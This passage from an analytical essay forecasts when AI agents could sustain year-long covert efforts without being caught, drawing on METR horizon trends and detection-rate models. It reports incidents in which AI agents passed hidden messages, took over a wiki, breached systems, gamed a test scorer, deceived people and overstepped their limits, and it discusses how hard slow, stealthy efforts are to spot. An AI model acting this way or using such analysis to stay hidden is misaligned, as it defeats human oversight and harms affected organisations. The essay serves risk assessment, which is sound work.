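These OpenAI cases were short and grew out of assigned tasks, and none was a slow attempt to gain influence. METR concluded that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked, so it resembles the cheating METR found in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the ten weeks of message boards came from many separate runs, not from one agent following a plan throughout.

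The test conditions could bias the delays in either direction. OpenAI had not extended its usual monitoring to the evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Agents in ordinary use may therefore be easier to catch than these were. But the test agents were very conspicuous, since they sent tens of thousands of messages and crashed the package store. An agent trying to stay hidden from people for a year would presumably do much less to attract attention.

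We also know about these cases only because somebody found them. Suppose agents start covert efforts at a steady rate throughout a year, each effort continues until someone finds it, and d is 5%. The efforts would last about 20 months on average. By the end of that year, people would have found only a quarter of them, and those would have lasted less than four months on average. Judging by the known cases alone would make discovery seem about five times as fast as it was.

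Discovering one effort can expose other, unrelated ones. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI widened its review and by 25 September had notified dozens of third parties, as MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports. Volunteers searched for more sites like the German wiki and kept finding them, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One of the original researchers told Fortune (2026) that the additional sites pointed to activity before and after the period they had described. A scandal at one company could therefore raise the detection rate everywhere for a while. OpenAI acknowledged several incidents only after third parties had made them public, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, so some might have stayed secret if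 outsiders hadn't found them.

A company could measure its own detection rate by planting harmless covert efforts and recording how long its staff took to find and stop them. If it ran 30 of them for ten months each and staff found none, d would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would find at least one 95% of the time. The result would hold only for efforts as well hidden as the planted ones.

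### What METR concluded about unauthorised deployments

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents operating autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

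The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions. A long software horizon is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent can hide. METR also found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

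METR's conclusion about hiding applies once a company is actively investigating. It doesn't cover how long an agent could avoid giving anyone a reason to investigate, which is the aim of a slow effort. In the Hugging Face case, agents passed messages through OpenAI's systems for nearly ten weeks while nobody understood the whole pattern, but OpenAI connected them with the breach within a day of the alert on 19 July. These agents weren't preparing to survive an investigation, though, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

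### More traces, but fewer people looking

The detection rate would probably change during a long effort. Every message, payment and permission leaves a record, so investigators have more to find as the months pass. But if a firm delegates more work to agents each month, its staff have less time to check each agent and may no longer know what normal activity looks like. The table compares a constant rate with one example of each effect.

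| Detection rate over the effort | Lasts 24 months |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 29% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point a month | 18% |
| Starts at 5% and halves every six months | 56% |

In the last case, the effort has a 54% chance of never being discovered, even if it continues indefinitely. Nearly all the risk of discovery comes in the first two years. This resembles Christiano's account, in which the systems that suppress influence-seeking eventually lose their advantage. If the detection rate rises instead, the agent has to finish or stop before the accumulated evidence exposes it.

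The 2026 incidents show that even many traces may not lead to quick discovery. The agents added roughly 17,000 posts to the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Hardly anyone read the site, so outside researchers didn't uncover the activity until weeks after it had ended. But the edit history survived, and the researchers could use it to rebuild the deleted pages. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare breach almost two months later by going back through old runs.

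For activity this conspicuous, the growing record probably matters more in the end. Firms can also have AI systems read records that their staff have no time for, so they can delegate more work without checking less of it, provided the AI systems doing the checking are trustworthy.

Longer records help much less when each action looks like ordinary work. An agent that adds one unneeded permission to its account every week leaves 26 log entries in six months, and each may look like thousands of legitimate ones. Spotting the pattern requires knowing which permissions the agent's job needs, and a firm may lose that knowledge as it hands more work to agents.

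## What dates the trend gives, and how they shift with the assumptions

An agent would have an even chance of finishing an indivisible year of work once its 50% horizon reached 2,000 hours. If the best models stood at about 40 hours in November 2026, as Faisal reports, their horizon still has to grow by a factor of 50. For a doubling time of T months, the wait in months is

T × log₂(2,000/40) = 5.6 × T

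At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait is 20 months and ends in July 2028. At 4.2 months, which is close to the rate for models released since 2023, the wait is 24 months and ends in November 2028. At METR's first published estimate of seven months, it is 40 months and ends in March 2030.

These dates look more exact than they are, because the 40-hour starting point is a rounded, second-hand figure. METR's trend also uses release dates, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Counting from its release would make every date below about two and a half months earlier.

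If the true starting horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, agents need one more doubling, which delays every date by 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more than near ones. One extra month per doubling delays a target 5.6 doublings away by nearly six months, and a target 14 doublings away by 14 months.

July 2028 is also only when such an agent could start. If it then had to wait on people for two years, as the XZ attackers did, it would finish in mid-2030.

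### Changing one assumption at a time

The first row below is the basic case. Each later row changes one thing about it, except the last two, which change two.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 4.2 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour start, a year's work, even odds | 5.6 | July 2028 | November 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3-hour start, for real work | 9.4 | September 2029 | March 2030 | May 2032 |
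| 99% reliability, constant hazard | 11.8 | May 2030 | December 2030 | September 2033 |
| 99% reliability, log-logistic curve | 13.9 | January 2031 | October 2031 | January 2035 |
| 5% monthly risk of detection for a year | 10.2 | December 2029 | June 2030 | October 2032 |
| Longest indivisible part takes a month | 2.0 | June 2027 | August 2027 | January 2028 |
| Fifty week-long parts, a tenth of failures fatal | 3.6 | December 2027 | February 2028 | December 2028 |
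| 3-hour start, month-long part | 5.7 | August 2028 | November 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3-hour start, 99% reliability (log-logistic) | 17.7 | March 2032 | January 2033 | March 2037 |

The three-hour starting point comes from OpenAI, whose October success rates implied a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on its own research tasks. Rounding up to three hours changes the date by about six weeks. Starting at three hours instead of 40 delays the date by just over a year at the fastest doubling rate and by more than two years at the slowest. The horizon of OpenAI's agents on those tasks seemed to double every five months, which would put a year-long horizon in October 2030.

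Requiring 99% reliability moves the date most. It adds 6.1 doublings if the hazard is constant, or 8.3 under METR's log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8. Both numbers come from the assumed curves, not from measurements.

A dangerous effort probably doesn't have to be that reliable. Anyone planning defences would worry about a 10% chance of success, which agents would reach much sooner. At the fastest rate, they would reach a 10% chance of finishing a year's work by May 2027 on the log-logistic curve, and by January 2028 with a constant hazard.

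A longer horizon can't remove the risk of detection. If that risk is 5% a month, an agent has a 54% chance of staying hidden for a year. To have a 50% chance of finishing a year's work undetected, it must be able to complete the work 93% of the time, which takes another 4.5 doublings of its horizon on the log-logistic curve. At 10% a month, the chance of staying hidden for a year is only 28%, so no horizon is long enough to give it a 50% chance of finishing undetected.

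Dividing the work makes the date earlier. If the longest part that an agent has to complete as a single task takes a month, and the rest is easy by comparison, the wait shrinks from 20 months to seven. With fifty week-long parts, the date depends on what share of failures are fatal. If 10% are, the agent needs a horizon of about 470 hours for even odds of success. If only 1% are, a 40-hour horizon is enough, and the date has already passed. That result assumes that agents do as well on the parts as on METR's tests and can retry each one safely.

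Two of these corrections nearly cancel each other out. Starting from three hours instead of 40 makes the required growth about 13 times larger, and needing a horizon of a month instead of a year makes it about 12 times smaller. So someone who thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate agents' skill at real work, but that a covert effort divides into month-long parts, should expect almost the same date as someone who rejects both claims.

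### What published forecasts cover

None of the published forecasts is about covert influence. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) make the forecast closest to the calculation above in *The Customer Is the Builder*, which is about whether firms will stop buying software once agents can build it for them. They fit a line to METR's horizons for leading models since 2023 and extend it to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). They estimate a doubling time of 129 days (4.2 months), with an interval of 102 to 154 days.

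Their trend line leaves out models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours, so it doesn't depend on the reported 40 hours. If the horizon keeps growing at their rate from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches a working month in June 2027 and a working year in September 2028. At the two ends of their interval for that rate, it reaches a working year in February 2028 or March 2029.

The same calculation gives 37 hours for September 2026, when Astra came out, which is close to the working week reported for it. This modestly supports the trend, since Astra was not used in the fit. But the interval reflects only the choice of models, not doubts about METR's tasks, and Malo and colleagues describe their dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues.

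*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projected faster growth. Naam reports that its fast version had agents finishing tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. Two months of work is three doublings beyond 40 hours, so even the benchmark is nearly a year behind that version. In an April 2026 update, the group's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the task horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working year between October 2028 and January 2029.

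Benjamin Todd extrapolated how much of Anthropic's research its own models carry out. According to thezvi, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The forecast covers one company's research, where people set the goals and check the results.

Some forecasts are much slower. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Their median date was 2050, and the median for the institute's superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could have a year-long software horizon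 well before it met that standard, so the gap of about two decades isn't purely a disagreement about the speed of progress.

Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. Naam doubts that agents are improving at real work as fast as they are on benchmarks. He accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a large gap between the two, since a factor of 100 is less than seven doublings. But closing a hundredfold gap would take two years at 3.6 months per doubling, and ten years at the 18 months that OpenAI's 80% results seemed to imply.

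Several recent forecasts have underestimated how fast task horizons grow. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 gives about six hours by September 2026. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisits forecasts made on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Within a month, the forecasts looked much too conservative.

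Sceptics of the fast forecasts had a mixed record too. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose fast line reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model would reach four hours that year. None did, but by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of between three and four hours, depending on the source. The fast line was wrong by months, although we can't tell from one data point whether its shape was right.

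### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that growth is speeding up comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. It had access to training data, computing budgets, the scores of unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's score on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

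Three unreleased models account for part of this estimate. Adding the newest models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the three between July and October. Thezvi concedes that without them, one could still argue that progress jumped only once, with Mythos, and had not sped up since.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Infobae notes that staff who used the best internal model claimed to be 12 times as productive on average, but that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if staff write code much faster, the company still has to wait for experiments to finish.

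Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much coding agents help researchers. In the second quarter, Anthropic produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Other METR staff disagreed with the assumptions, and only Claude had checked the mathematics. Doubling each researcher's output also would not necessarily double the rate at which models improve, because research needs computing power too.

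#### How far the result holds up

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, told critics that the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold it, but without the evidence, readers have to rely on the judgement of METR's researchers.

Ord reads the public scores differently because Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress was about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic left out, not on these scores. METR does say that the omitted evidence made it take the result more seriously. Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the claim against public data, expecting to cast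 doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

Anthropic may also have been catching up, since its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

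OpenAI's results suggest a milder acceleration. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

If five points correspond to one doubling, as they did for the 80% horizons of models METR had tested, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means it doubles every 3.7 months. Both are close to the rates in the table. The horizons of public models also don't show that progress has recently become twice as fast. They rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. Both horizons are uncertain enough that progress could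 have sped up somewhat without showing in this comparison, which also excludes Anthropic's unreleased models.

METR's result could make the dates earlier. If horizons now grow 1.9 times as fast as in METR's fit for models since 2023, they would double every 69 days and reach a working year in December 2027, seven months before the basic date. With Ord's factor of 1.4, they would reach it in May 2028. If the 3.6-month rate already includes some of the acceleration, multiplying that rate by 1.9 would count that part twice.

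A further speed-up would matter more. METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. *AI 2027* did not forecast a doubling of research speed until early 2027, so on this measure events are ahead of the scenario, even though its forecast for horizons was too fast. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and he called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

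### What could slow growth

One reason to expect slower growth is that developers may be using up an easy source of progress, which is giving reinforcement learning a larger share of their computing power. While that share was small, they could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total supply of chips. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total, and expanding the total at recent rates would eventually cost trillions of dollars.

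How much a slowdown would delay the dates depends on when it starts. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, it would be about 520 hours at the end of 2027 and would reach 2,000 hours in February 2029, seven months later than in the basic case. If the slowdown came at the start of 2027, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in January 2030.

Long tasks are also harder to learn from, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and long tasks take longer to produce them. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, one attempt at a task that takes a person a working year would take about 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous running. If the developer scores only the final result, that attempt yields one success or failure. Scoring intermediate steps would give feedback sooner, but someone would have to know which steps lead to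 success, and a step that looks useful at first may turn out much later to be a mistake.

Longer tasks also cost more, and agents may waste more of the money. People who had worked on speeding up the training of a small language model told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. If agents' returns keep flattening as they did on that project, an agent could have a long enough horizon to do a project but cost more to run than the project is worth. A covert agent using somebody else's computing budget would not have to justify the cost in the same way, though heavy spending might expose it.

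Companies could also slow down deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed, according to The Indian Express. A six-month halt to training would delay the dates by about six months if growth then resumed at its old rate. Halving the growth rate from now on would delay the basic date by 20 months. A halt to releases alone would hold back only the public models, while more capable agents could already be at work inside the companies, with access to the developers' own systems.

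### Whether growth must outrun every exponential

Some forecasts, including *AI 2027*, predict that each doubling will take less time than the last. One argument for this is that a system able to carry out projects of any length as well as people can would have a horizon with no upper limit. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such a system is ever to exist, growth must at some point become faster than any exponential.

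Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of doublings is then

3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

and the horizon becomes unlimited in November 2029. Rodriguez describes a steeper version, in which developers make two years' worth of progress in one year, then in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. However long that series continues, it adds up to less than two years.

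Doublings could get shorter because AI speeds up the research that produces the next model, or because long tasks have much in common. Someone who can manage a six-month project may need few new skills for a year-long one, whereas going from one minute to two might require a new kind of reasoning. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty levels off for tasks between two and 30 minutes, which shows that steady improvement in ability can produce uneven growth in the horizon. Nobody has shown that difficulty levels off again for tasks of several months.

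The argument doesn't establish when the curve has to bend, since the doubling time could stay constant until agents were managing ten-year projects and horizons could still become unlimited later. It also depends on treating an unlimited horizon as the right goal. But people abandon or fail at long projects too, and a system could match them without succeeding half the time at every project length.

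Whether the doublings speed up or slow down changes the projected wait for a year-long effort less than one might expect. The table compares the waits from November 2026 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more.

| What the agent needs | Each doubling 10% shorter | All 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work, even odds | 6.8 months | 7.2 months | 7.6 months |
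| A year's work, even odds | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| A year's work at 99% (log-logistic) | 28 months | 50 months | 100 months |
| The same, from a 3-hour start | 30 months | 64 months | 158 months |

The three assumptions give dates less than four weeks apart for a month-long task, but more than ten years apart for a year's real work at 99% reliability. So anyone who thinks a covert effort is safely distant because it demands high reliability is also assuming that growth won't accelerate.

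Another year of measurements may not show which curve is right. By November 2027, the three curves would give horizons of about 580, 400 and 320 hours. The highest is less than twice the lowest, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, where the top of the interval was 13 times the bottom.
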